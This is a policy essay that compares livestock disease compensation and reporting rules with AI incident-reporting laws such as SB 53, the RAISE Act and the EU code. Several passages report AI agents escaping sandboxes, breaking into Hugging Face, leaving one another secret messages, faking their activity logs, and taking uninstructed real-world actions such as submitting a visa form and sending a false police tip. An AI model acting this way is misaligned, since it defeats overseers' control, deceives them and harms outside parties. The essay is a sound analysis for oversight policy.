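In the full model, the farmer is risk-averse, thinks about future years, and has one more reason to report, because private culling may fail to clear the disease. The government can't see how much care a farm takes or how much infection it has, so it can't tailor the fine to each farm. It has to set one fine high enough to persuade even the farmer with the least reason to report.

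The model assumes that a farmer who stays silent and culls privately loses as much business as one who reports. The Dutch farmers who delayed reports to get deliveries out evidently expected to lose less by waiting. When farmers expect this, the payment or the fine has to be larger than in the model.

A generous payment weakens a farmer's reason to prevent infection. For example, a farm might earn 100 when healthy and spend 10 of it on biosecurity. If the government covers every loss from an infection, including lost business, a farm that skips biosecurity keeps 100 even if it is infected, while one that pays for it keeps 90. The farmer then has no financial reason to spend the 10. Gramig and colleagues conclude that the farmer must bear part of the loss, which makes the payment a weaker reason to report.

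Their answer is to use a fine to get farms to report and the payment to reward care. If officials could observe care directly, they would refuse to pay any farm that fell short of a required standard. They usually can't, so they can judge care by the share of the herd that is infected and pay less when it is high. That share is a poor guide to care when a disease spreads so fast that careful farms also lose most of their animals, and for such diseases the researchers suggest paying at the ordinary rate.

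Belgium and the Netherlands had moved partly in this direction by 1999, after outbreaks of swine fever and foot-and-mouth disease. They paid nothing for dead animals and only part of the value of sick ones, so a farmer who waited to report lost money even without a formal fine.

### Fraser's narrow window

Fraser (2016), in *Compensation Payments and Animal Disease*, disagreed that a single payment must fail. In his main example, the livestock are worth 100, and biosecurity costs 10 and raises the chance of escaping disease from 55% to 75%. Secretly selling sick animals brings in 50, and a farmer who hides an infection has a 10% chance of being caught and fined an amount equal to the payment.

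If we ignore risk aversion, a farmer does better by reporting than by selling quietly when 1.1 times the payment is more than 50, so the payment must be above about 45.5. Biosecurity is worth its cost when 20% of the gap between 100 and the payment is more than 10, so the payment must also be below 50. A payment between these limits gives the farmer reason both to invest in biosecurity and to report. Risk aversion widens the range slightly, and the table gives Fraser's results for the more risk-averse of his two farmers.

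| Case | Payments that bring both care and a report |
|---|---|
| Main example | 45.2 to 50.5 |
| Biosecurity costs 8 | 45.2 to 60.3 |
| Biosecurity costs 12 | None |
| Quiet sale brings 45 | 40.7 to 50.5 |
| Quiet sale brings 55 | 49.6 to 50.5 |
| Chance of being caught is 15% | 43.1 to 50.5 |
| Chance of being caught is 5% | 47.4 to 50.5 |
| Chance of escaping disease is 25% without care, 45% with it | None |

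So a single payment can work, but a government would need to know the farmer's costs precisely to set the right amount. The payment also relies on a fine, so the government is really using two instruments. Without the fine, the floor in the simple calculation rises to 50 and meets the ceiling. Fraser's result depends on that fine, so it doesn't refute Gramig and colleagues, but it does show that the fine can be modest.

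Where disease is common, Fraser suggests keeping the payment and subsidising biosecurity. In the last case in the table, cutting the cost of biosecurity from 10 to 8 opens a range from 45 to 56.8. USDA now offers a similar subsidy, covering up to 75% of the cost of the most urgent biosecurity improvements.

### Repeat infections on American poultry farms

American policy since 2014 has roughly followed the path the theory would predict. In the 2014–15 outbreak, APHIS at first paid farms in full whether or not they had a biosecurity plan. The outbreak cost nearly $1 billion, including $200 million in indemnities, and APHIS blamed poor biosecurity for some of the infections. From 2016, larger farms had to state that they had a plan and were following it. From 2018, state agencies audited the plans every two years, mostly by reviewing paperwork.

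A larger outbreak began in 2022. By November 2024, the virus had infected 67 commercial premises at least twice, and 19 of them three or more times, according to APHIS's *Payment of Indemnity and Compensation for Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza* (2024), published in the Federal Register. The government had paid these premises about $227 million in indemnities. The agency worried that farmers would neglect biosecurity if they expected it to keep paying.

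The agency therefore tightened the conditions for payment at the end of 2024. To be paid for a later infection in the same outbreak, a farm that has had the virus must now pass an audit, normally in person, before it restocks, and then a virtual audit every six months until its state is free of the disease. Farms in the buffer zone around an infected farm must pass an audit before bringing in new birds. The agency prefers in-person audits because an auditor in the barn may hear air moving through a hole that a phone camera would miss.

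It is hard to tell how much of this is carelessness. APHIS accepts that a farm can catch the virus twice even with a perfect plan, and its own studies found that being near an infected farm raised the risk, as did waterfowl near turkey farms. APHIS also reports that none of the previously infected farms that volunteered for an audit caught the virus again within 180 days, but farms that volunteer are probably more careful than the rest.

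*Payment of Indemnity and Compensation for Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza* (APHIS, 2025) reports that by December 2025 the number of premises infected at least twice had risen to 126, including 39 infected three or more times. The 126 premises had received about $482 million, or 31% of the $1.533 billion paid in indemnities since 2022. These running totals include infections from before the new rule, so they can't show whether the audits work. It's also unclear how much spending has grown, because when APHIS (2024) announced the rule, it put the earlier payments to these farms at $365 million, but the rule itself gives $227 million.

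### Australia's shared bill

In Australia, growers and their industries share the cost of responding to pests. The Emergency Plant Pest Response Deed, in force since 2005, is a contract between the federal, state and territory governments and plant industry bodies. It sorts pests into four categories according to who gains from getting rid of them. Governments pay the whole cost of responding to a pest that mainly threatens the public or the environment. They pay 80% in the next category, then 50%, then 20% for a pest that mainly threatens the industry's own profits. The affected industries pay the rest, usually through levies on growers. A similar agreement for animal diseases uses the same four splits.

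If the authorities destroy a grower's crop under an approved response plan, the grower can claim reimbursement. This can include profit lost while the land has to lie fallow, which goes further than the American poultry scheme. A grower who quietly ploughs in a diseased crop can't claim, because there is no approved plan to claim under.

Because growers share the cost of a response, each has some reason to want neighbours to be careful and report early. In a $10 million response to a pest in the 50% category, for example, growers collectively owe $5 million. But each grower's share of the levy is small, and the deed relies on reimbursement to get growers to report their own pests.

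### How good is the evidence on reporting?

Most of the case for indemnity comes from models and officials' experience, and very little comes from measuring what farmers do at different payment levels. When APHIS published its 2026 payment table, it said that predictable values support early reporting but gave no figures on reporting.

A 1999 model of cattle tuberculosis in New Zealand, by Bicknell and colleagues, agrees with the theory. As Fraser describes it, ending compensation in the model led farmers to do more to control disease within their herds but to test less for it. Gramig and colleagues also cite work by Kuchler and Hamm from 2000 on how American sheep farmers responded to prices under a federal bounty for scrapie, a fatal brain disease. Such data come closer to a test, but they are hard to interpret, because if a higher bounty brings in more sick sheep, farmers may be reporting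 better or preventing less.

The February 2025 rise in the payment for hens, which multiplied the rate by 2.41 overnight, would make a poor natural experiment. USDA raised the rate to help farms restock faster, and a farmer with a barn full of dying hens has little chance of hiding them, whatever the payment. The best test would compare reports of a mild disease that farmers can hide across otherwise similar regions with different payments.

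### What does a developer lose?

The poultry scheme depends on sick birds being worth little to a farmer who doesn't report them. An AI model that has misbehaved in a test can keep earning money as before. In Fraser's example, this is like raising the value of an unreported sale from 50 to, say, 90. The lowest payment that would bring a report then rises to about 82, while the highest that would still leave farmers a reason to take care stays at 50, so no payment achieves both.

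A scheme for AI would therefore have to choose which losses to cover. Response and forensic costs are the easiest because they are invoiced, much as disposal and disinfection are on a farm. But they are a small part of what a large developer fears, so covering them would rarely change its decision whether to report. A public fund could still help by paying only for investigations whose findings go to the regulator. This would give smaller developers a reason to share findings they might otherwise keep with their lawyers.

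A farmer who reports a disease is usually its main victim, whereas the victims of the Hugging Face break-in were organisations other than the developer. Compensating a developer for what it owes its victims would in effect subsidise harm. Paying the victims directly makes more sense and would give them a reason to come forward. Otherwise, a company that finds a small intrusion may change its passwords and tell no one.

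A victims' fund could also encourage developers to report by recovering all its money from a developer that hid an incident but only part of it from one that reported promptly. In the earlier invented example, reporting cost $200 million and exposure would cost $301 million including the penalty. If the fund paid $50 million of the victims' claims against a developer that reported, reporting would become worthwhile once the chance of exposure passed 50%, instead of about 67%. Reports from victims would raise the chance of exposure. The fund would still have to charge a developer that reported promptly something, or it would recreate the problem of full payment.

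Income lost while a model is off the market is probably the largest loss and the least suitable for compensation. APHIS can look up a hen's value in a table, but no table shows what a withdrawn model would have earned. An estimate would have to account for customers who moved to the company's other models and those who would have left anyway. Losses from incidents during internal tests are even harder to value. After OpenAI's six-day training pause, an accountant could have added up the cost of the idle computing time, but not the value of six days' lead over competitors. Full payment for lost income would also come closest to leaving a company better off after an incident than without one, as when an infected farm does better than a healthy one.

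An indemnity would pay almost nothing for near misses because they cause little or no loss, even though regulators would learn a lot from them. A fixed fee per report would be a bounty, and a developer running thousands of tests could produce as many reportable near misses as it liked.

### Would a mutual pool work better?

Developers could instead insure one another by paying into a pool that covers agreed losses from incidents a member reports on time. Taxpayers would not have to compensate technology companies, and premiums could reflect each member's safety record. Gramig and colleagues point out that American livestock indemnities lack this feature because farms pay no premiums.

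A pool would be difficult to run with so few frontier developers. If it had six equal members, a $60 million claim would cost each of them $10 million, including the claimant. The other five would want to inspect the claimant's safeguards before agreeing to share its losses. Few companies would let rivals into their laboratories, but an independent auditor could do the inspection. A single flaw in widely used software might also cause losses at several members at once, which the pool could struggle to cover.

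Raising a member's premium after each report would also discourage reporting, just as no-claims discounts lead some drivers to pay for small repairs themselves. Cyber insurers already have this problem with firms that conceal forensic findings. The premium should rise most after incidents that a member failed to report and after audits that find weak safeguards.

### A deposit that silence would forfeit

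A returnable bond takes money from developers up front instead of compensating them for losses. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, suggest it as part of a voluntary system in which developers report safety information to governments, independent experts and one another. Developers would pay the bond before joining and get it back in stages if they took part in good faith. The proposal is one sentence long and does not specify the size of the deposit, who would hold it or who would judge good faith.

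A developer that has had no incidents must get its deposit back too, or the system would punish safety. The deposit therefore works as F, the penalty for hiding, paid in advance. Putting the earlier figures into the inequality gives a rough size of just over $700 million, or just over $100 million if reporting carried no legal cost. A $700 million deposit that earned no interest would cost the developer about $35 million a year at a 5% rate, and much less if the holder paid interest.

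Returning the money in stages weakens the bond. Once the developer has half of the $700 million back, hiding an incident has an expected cost of 0.2 × ($300 million + $350 million), or $130 million, against $200 million for reporting it, so the developer would hide it. A better design would hold the full deposit for as long as the developer trains frontier models and release it some years after it stops.

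Getting developers to join is harder. Kolt and colleagues propose that companies should receive others' safety information only if they contribute their own, which gives them a reason to join. But a company well ahead of its rivals might expect to learn less than it shares, and a company with something to hide has the most reason to stay out. A government could require the deposit by law, but it would then need someone with access to the developer's records to decide when to keep the money.

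### Rich companies and careless ones

American poultry payments don't depend on need, so wealth alone doesn't settle whether AI developers should be paid, though people will object to paying those that can easily afford their own losses. More than 97% of turkeys and 99% of broilers live on farms too large for the exemption from biosecurity rules. The stronger objection is that a developer that files a report usually keeps its model. APHIS destroys a farmer's birds to protect everyone else, and the US Constitution requires compensation for property taken for public use. If a government ordered a developer to delete a model, the case for payment would be much closer to the farmer's.

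A company's wealth does affect how large the payment must be. A legislature is unlikely to approve the $140 million in the earlier example. A smaller company, with less at stake, might report in return for help with forensic bills alone.

A more practical answer to the worry about carelessness is to require an inspection, as poultry farmers must now pass one before restocking if they want to be covered for the next infection. Any fund or pool for AI incidents could set the same condition, with an outside auditor checking the test environment before the developer restarts. This would have applied to OpenAI, whose agents escaped again a day after it repaired a server and resumed testing.

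## What should start the reporting clock, and how long should it run?

American payments to poultry farmers give them a reason to report disease quickly, but AI developers have no similar incentive, so the law has to set a deadline. I think the event that starts the clock matters more than the length of the deadline, because a developer never has to report an event that doesn't start it. Comparisons of American AI laws tend to stress the length, such as California's 15 days against New York's 72 hours.

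### Three clocks for disease

The reporting clock starts earliest for farmers. Under the EU's Animal Health Law of 2016, people in charge of animals must notify the authorities immediately if they have any reason to suspect one of the most serious listed diseases, such as foot-and-mouth. Even if they don't suspect a particular disease, they must tell a vet about abnormal deaths, other serious signs of disease or a significant fall in production with no known cause. EU plant-health law similarly requires growers to report a quarantine pest as soon as they suspect one.

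A government has to notify WOAH later, once it has confirmed the disease. It then has 24 hours to report certain events, including the first appearance of a listed disease in the country, its return after eradication, a new strain, or a sudden change in how far or how severely it spreads. The government then sends weekly updates until the event is over. For listed diseases already established in a country, a report every six months is enough.

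The International Health Regulations work differently again. Until the revision of 2005, which took effect in 2007, governments had to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of only three diseases: cholera, plague and yellow fever. They must now report any event that may amount to an international emergency, whatever its cause. National authorities have 48 hours to assess an urgent report from within the country, and another 24 hours to notify WHO if the assessment shows that they must. The assessment uses four questions:

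1. Is the public-health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

Two yes answers are enough to require notification. A few diseases, such as smallpox, always require it. If WHO hears of an event from someone else, it can ask the government to verify the report, and the government has 24 hours to give at least a first reply, even if it had decided to keep quiet.

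### Suspicion, infection and harm

All three clocks can start before any harm occurs. The WOAH clock, which requires the most proof, starts when a laboratory confirms an infection, even if nobody yet knows how many farms it will ruin.

The case for starting at suspicion is simple arithmetic. Suppose that checking a suspicion costs c, that catching a real outbreak earlier saves V, and that the suspicion has a probability q of being right. Checking is worthwhile if

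q × V > c

If a check costs $50,000, including the farm's losses while it is isolated, and responding earlier to a real outbreak saves $10 million, checking is worth the money whenever the chance of a real outbreak is above 0.5%. At that threshold, 199 reports in 200 are false alarms, so a system with many false alarms may be working well. But the farmer pays much of the cost of a check and receives little of the savings, so the law has to impose the duty to report.

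The same reasoning applies to AI incidents, although nobody has good figures for c or V. A check might cost more for AI if it means stopping a test that has used millions of dollars' worth of computing time. A first notice that doesn't require stopping anything would keep c low.

It is less clear that stricter international rules make reports arrive sooner. *Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection* (Chan, Brewer and colleagues, 2010) analysed WHO's public outbreak reports from 1996 to 2009, measuring delays from the estimated start of each outbreak. The rate at which people discovered outbreaks rose by 7.3% a year, which compounds to a rate 2.5 times as high over 13 years. The rate at which the public heard of them rose by 6.2% a year. But the revised regulations were in force for only the last few years of that period, and the internet was spreading news of outbreaks faster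 throughout, so the study can't show how much the regulations contributed to the shorter delays. When WHO's regions were analysed separately, only the Western Pacific showed a statistically significant improvement in discovery.

### The AI rules side by side

The three American state laws share one definition of a "critical safety incident", and it has four categories. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, sets them out:

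- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or their alteration or theft, if it leads to death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

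The federal guidance of October 2026 starts instead with control incidents and near misses. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) comes from NIST (the US standards institute), the National Security Agency and CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) It defines a control incident as an event in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set on a task, or the measures that keep humans in charge. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A control near miss stops short of this but creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

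"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take the action. If a hacker hides instructions in a web page and an agent follows them, the result isn't a control incident under the guidance, although it may still be a cybersecurity incident. A control incident also need not involve hacking. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes Anthropic's visa applications case, in which a model was supposed to complete a practice form. When that form failed to load, the model found the real one on a government website and submitted it.

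| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | Recipient | Near misses | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable police or safety agency | Only some cases of deception | Yes, if the event meets the definition |
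| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A determination that one occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | New office in the Department of Financial Services; police or safety agency for imminent risk | As in California | As in California |
| Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 or 2028 | Facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | Emergency management agency and attorney general; police or safety agency for imminent risk | As in California | As in California |
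| EU AI Act and code of practice, duties since August 2025 | Awareness that a model was involved in a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No | Uncertain for models not on the EU market |
| US federal guidance, October 2026 | A control incident or near miss | None in law, because the guidance is voluntary | NIST, NSA and CISA | Yes | Yes, including training and testing |

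Law firms give different start dates for Illinois's frontier AI act. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the core duties, including incident reports, begin on January 1, 2028. Both could be right if the act takes effect a year before those duties begin. A cautious developer would prepare for the earlier date.

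The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets specific deadlines. A developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Unlike the American states, Europe has a deadline that covers a cyberattack by an AI agent in which nobody is hurt. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026 from an AI governance think tank, notes that OpenAI did notify EU authorities about the Hugging Face break-in.

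A federal statute could replace this patchwork. The Great American AI Act of 2026, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, would build a national framework on the state laws, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). The country still had no comprehensive federal AI law in September. In October, the White House's AI task force declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and a few days later it assigned a Pentagon official, Emil Michael, to design a disclosure process. Farmers must also report immediately, but they know what to report and whom to call.

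### Why the break-in fell below California's threshold

On August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified at a state Assembly committee hearing that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. His office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Neither statement explains how the law's definition of a reportable incident applies to the break-in.

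*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) had already done so in July. Three of the four categories require actual harm of a kind that the break-in didn't cause. The remaining category, deception, requires the model to use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. The incident must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.

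Arnold and Llerena found the first element arguable, because the agents bypassed their restrictions but might simply have used every available means to finish the task. They thought the second was arguably met, since OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking inside a sandbox, not to provoke an attack on a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats the exclusion for evaluations as covering the whole test. Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading fits the wording better, because the law excludes only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". They considered the third element the hardest to satisfy, because the financial harm was limited and nobody was injured.

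The evidence on the first element has since become stronger. METR's report, published 16 days after the hearing, found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs looks much more like deceiving the developer than breaking through a wall does. The third element remains in doubt, so Snow's conclusion may still be correct. But the law made the duty to report depend on facts that only an investigation could establish, and the investigation took until late August. If the state's 15 days had started on July 20, when OpenAI found the Hugging Face credentials, they would have run out on August 4.

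A test that requires every element is also much harder to meet than one that requires two out of four. Suppose that each element of an unclear event has a 60% chance of being met, independently of the others. The chance of meeting all three elements of the deception category is 0.6³, or about 22%. Under the health regulations' rule, the chance of at least two yes answers to four questions is about 82%. The elements of a real event wouldn't be independent, but even a large correction for that would leave a gap. One could write similar questions for AI: was the impact serious, was the behaviour unexpected, did it or could it reach systems outside the developer, and could it happen again in other models or at other companies? The break-in would have had at least two yes answers on the day OpenAI understood what had happened.

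### What would change the threshold

OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, but since the break-in they have called for strengthening SB 53. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. SB 1047 would also have required annual outside audits of safety practices. Wiener told KQED in July that he still considers SB 53 strong but that the work isn't finished. Responding to the criticism, Newsom's office said SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change.

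GovAI's recommendations are more specific. It wants mandatory reports of near misses, as well as of incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. It would also require independent investigations of the most serious events, specify which data developers must preserve, and make it easier to trace an agent to the company running it. Such tracing would have helped Hugging Face in July, when it knew that an AI agent had attacked it but didn't know whose agent it was.

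SB 53 does not exclude internal models. The state's reporting form has a field for whether an incident involved internal use, and large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use. The main obstacle to reporting internal incidents is that the law requires injury, catastrophe or proven deception. Adding "internal use" to the law without changing that requirement would bring in very few reports.

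The federal definition of a control incident would be a better starting point. It clearly covers the break-in and doesn't require anyone to work out an agent's intentions. Its weakness is the word "significant", which a developer could read narrowly. A state could reduce that problem by listing events that always count, as the health regulations do with smallpox. Obvious candidates would be an agent entering another organisation's systems and an agent disabling a monitor.

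California could use the federal text without passing another law. Under the statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, the Office of Emergency Services may designate federal guidance as a substitute for the state's reporting rules if the guidance's reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chose the substitute would break state law by failing to follow it, so voluntary guidance could become binding. But a developer can also stay with the state's narrower rule and has little reason to choose a wider one, so an amendment would be more reliable.

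### How much do 12 days matter?

With a wider trigger, the length of the deadline begins to matter. OpenAI had several warnings before its agents entered Hugging Face's systems on July 11. Suppose the law had covered control incidents and each warning had started a new clock.

| Warning | Report due in 72 hours | Report due in 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| June 27: monitoring tool raises an alert | June 30 | July 12 |
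| July 5: responders find a compromised server | July 8 | July 20 |
| July 20: staff find Hugging Face credentials | July 23 | August 4 |

Under a 72-hour deadline, a regulator would have received two reports before the break-in, compared with none under a 15-day deadline. A report of an even earlier warning, in late May, would have arrived in time under either deadline. A report alone wouldn't have stopped the test, because someone at the agency would have had to understand it and have the power to act. Still, an outsider who read that agents had administrator control of a server might have asked why the company was about to resume testing.

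This exercise also depends on what counts as knowing. SB 53 starts its clock when a developer discovers an incident. OpenAI could argue that it discovered nothing in June, since its leaders hadn't grasped what the early signals meant. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Illinois clock starts when a developer learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and New York's law works the same way. Under that wording, the clock starts once the developer has the facts, even if nobody senior has drawn the conclusion. For a company whose main failure is poor escalation, this difference matters more than the 12 days.

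### The Philadelphia tip

The Philadelphia police complained that Anthropic took roughly two months to detect and report the false tip from its model. Hoefer gives only approximate dates, so suppose that the model sent the tip on July 15, and Anthropic detected it on September 25 and notified the police on October 5. Detection would have taken 72 days and notification 10.

| Rule | Would it cover the tip? | Deadline if it did |
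|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Almost certainly not, without an injury or proven deception | October 10 |
| RAISE Act and Illinois law, if in force | Same answer | September 28 |
| EU code of practice | Probably not, without serious harm | October 10, using the longest period |
| Federal guidance | Probably, as a control incident | None |

A 72-hour deadline would have cut the total delay from 82 days to 75. A 24-hour deadline would have cut it to 73.

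The report would also have gone to the wrong recipient. Under SB 53, an ordinary report goes to a California emergency office, which may pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. A city police department in Pennsylvania doesn't clearly fit that list. Under the 24-hour rule, a report goes to the police only if the developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and any such risk from a July tip had probably passed by late September. The federal guidance treats coordination with affected parties as separate from notifying the government, and a binding law should do the same.

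### Do short deadlines produce poor reports?

A developer doesn't know much three days into an incident. OpenAI's count of other affected services grew from a few in July to dozens of organisations by November. Requiring a full account within 72 hours would produce guesswork, or a document from which lawyers had removed anything uncertain. It would also take engineers away from containing the incident.

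Disease systems avoid this problem by requiring little information at first. A farmer who suspects foot-and-mouth makes a phone call, and the state's vets do the diagnosis. WOAH's weekly updates can correct the first notification. The EU's code of practice similarly calls for an initial report, updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Arnold and Llerena also favour a simple notice followed by a thorough report when speed would interfere with the response.

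Under SB 53, a report already needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short and plain statement of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. An engineer could write that in an hour. But amending the report is optional. A developer that learns more "may" file an amended report, so it can leave an incomplete or mistaken one uncorrected. New York's law has the same optional wording, according to a close restatement by IRMI, an insurance publisher. However, New York's new office can make rules about information after an incident, so it could require follow-up reports without new legislation.

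The questions that Arnold and Llerena wanted OpenAI to answer can be divided between the two stages. A developer should be able to tell a regulator on the first day whether any harm is continuing, when it detected the event and whether it has warned the people affected. The later report should cover how difficult the sandbox was to escape, which prompts and incentives the agents had, and whether earlier incidents should have alerted the company. I would drop SB 53's requirement to give reasons from the first notice, because the developer would have to make a legal argument before it knows the facts.

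The first deadline could be as short as 24 hours, which Apollo Research (2025), an AI safety organisation, proposed for incidents that threaten national security. That seems feasible for a notice of a few lines, and it matches the time governments have to notify WOAH. For an event confined to a developer's own systems, 72 hours is probably enough and would let staff rule out a simple configuration error before reporting.

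A two-stage system works only if regulators don't treat every correction to the first notice as evidence of deceit.

### Would a wide trigger flood the recipient?

The number of reports could be very large. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that many of the companies' researchers think hundreds or even thousands of sandbox escapes may have happened over the summer. A thousand escapes in 90 days would mean about 11 reports a day, not counting near misses. A state emergency office that also handles wildfires and earthquakes could not investigate them all.

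Apollo Research compares the difficulty to one that a company's security team faces. A definition that is too narrow misses attacks, one that is too wide creates unnecessary work, and one that is too complicated gives the attacker time while people argue about whether it applies. SB 53's deception category is both too narrow and too complicated.

WOAH manages the volume of reports by sorting them by novelty. A disease's first appearance must be reported within a day, while further cases of an established disease go into a six-monthly report. An AI rule could similarly require a developer to send an immediate notice if an agent reached an outside system, behaved in a new way, or defeated a safeguard that the developer relied on. Repeated, contained events would go into a monthly table. Under this rule, OpenAI's 80-odd losses of control would have produced perhaps a handful of urgent notices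 and a few pages of routine data. This fits with Arnold and Llerena's suggestion that regulators should be able to drop a type of event from the rules once they understand it well.

If one developer's near misses doubled after a new model arrived, the monthly table of routine data would show it even if no single event looked alarming. To compare developers fairly, a regulator would need the number of tests each had run and a common scale of severity. Under the federal guidance, developers should set criteria and severity scores for incidents and near misses, but the details of severity scoring are left to future work. Until a shared scale exists, each company will decide for itself which events are urgent, so a serious one could go unnoticed in a long table.

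For now, California has the opposite problem. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The state's first annual summary of critical safety incidents is due on January 1, 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*), and it could be very short under the current definition.

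### Does a discovery clock reward slow discovery?

If the clock starts at detection, a developer that scans its logs every night will face many more deadlines than one that never scans them, which can never miss a deadline. In the Philadelphia case, none of the rules in the table would count Anthropic's 72 days without detection against it.

I think the obvious fix, starting the clock when the event occurs, would backfire. Anthropic would already have been weeks past its deadline when it found the tip in September, so reporting would have meant admitting that it was late. A company in that position has a strong reason to say nothing, and one that fears ending up there has a reason not to search its old records.

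It would be better to keep starting the clock at discovery but make discovery harder to postpone. The Dutch thresholds for poultry farmers do this by tying the duty to report to things a farmer can count, so farmers must report even if nobody suspects avian influenza. AI developers could use similar signs, such as a sandboxed agent connecting to the internet, using a credential that nobody gave it, gaining administrator rights or switching off a monitor. If the law listed these signs, the clock would start when staff saw one, without any debate about deception or catastrophic risk. Many of the alerts would turn out to be harmless, just as many hens die of causes other than avian influenza.

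Automated monitoring can make it harder to say when a developer learned of an incident than when a farmer learned of a sick animal. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October that frontier developers had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during testing, because there is too much data for people to review. If one of those systems flags an escape and no employee reads the alert for three weeks, a lawyer could argue either way about whether the developer had learned of the escape, under a "discovery" standard and even under "reasonable belief". The law could settle this by treating an alert as known to the developer after a fixed period, such as 24 hours, whether or not anyone has opened it. That might tempt developers to make their monitors less sensitive, so the rule would also need minimum standards for monitoring.

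Every report should also give three dates: when the event occurred, when the developer detected it and when the developer notified others. SB 53 requires only the date of the incident, although the office can see when the report arrives. With all three dates, a regulator could compare detection times across developers and over the years, much as Chan and colleagues did for outbreaks. The figures would exclude events that nobody found, and a developer could still dispute when it detected an event. But a company that routinely took two months to notice its agents' mistakes would have to report that delay, even if it met every deadline.

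## Would legal protection for those who report bring in candid reports?

A deadline can force a developer to file a report, but not to write a frank one. Whoever drafts it knows that a federal agency, a state attorney general and the lawyers of anyone harmed may read it. A safe harbor removes some of that risk, which lowers L, the legal cost of reporting in the reporting inequality. In the earlier invented example, that isn't enough to make reporting worthwhile, but it means other instruments don't need to be as strong. With a 20% chance of exposure, each $1 million taken off L cuts the concealment penalty a government needs by $5 million.

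### Four protections under one name

Officials and companies use "immunity" and "safe harbor" loosely, for protections that come from different authorities and stop different people.

| Protection | What it stops | Who can grant it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity from fines | A penalty for the reported event | The regulator that would impose the fine, or a legislature | That regulator only, unless a statute goes further |
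| Bar on use as evidence | Use of the report against the reporter | A legislature; a regulator can promise only for itself | The courts and agencies that the statute covers |
| Exemption from public-records requests | Release of the government's copy | The legislature whose records law applies | The agencies that hold the report |
| Protection from private lawsuits | Claims by people who were harmed | Congress, or a state for claims under its own law | Private plaintiffs and the courts |

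Border biosecurity has the simplest immunity from fines. A traveller who declares a prohibited mango on arrival in the United States loses the mango but pays no penalty. New Zealand fines people NZ$400 for failing to declare such goods, but its airports have amnesty bins where they can discard them before inspection. Florida runs an amnesty for exotic pets, including illegal ones, because an owner who fears a fine may release a python into a swamp instead. A traveller who declares fruit loses only the fruit, which a detector dog had a fair chance of finding anyway. An AI developer that reports an incident may lose much more, and faces a far smaller chance of exposure if it stays silent.

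American law requires hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused. Private parties can't use those reports as evidence in a civil lawsuit unless the reporter knew the information was false.

A 1986 federal law protects vaccine makers from many private lawsuits. People who believe a vaccine injured them must first apply to a compensation programme funded by a tax on each dose. The law also requires manufacturers and health workers to report certain injuries. A manufacturer that intentionally and wrongfully withholds safety information from the government can lose its protection from punitive damages, the extra sums courts award as punishment.

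That last condition matters for AI too, because protection from lawsuits can discourage reporting if developers get it without having to report. Suppose private claims make up $200 million of the $300 million that exposure would cost the developer in the earlier example. If the law blocked those claims for everyone, the expected cost of hiding would fall from $60.2 million to 0.2 × ($100 million + $1 million), or $20.2 million, and the developer would have even less reason to report. If only developers that reported got the protection, the expected cost of hiding would stay at $60.2 million.

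### What a hospital can keep out of court

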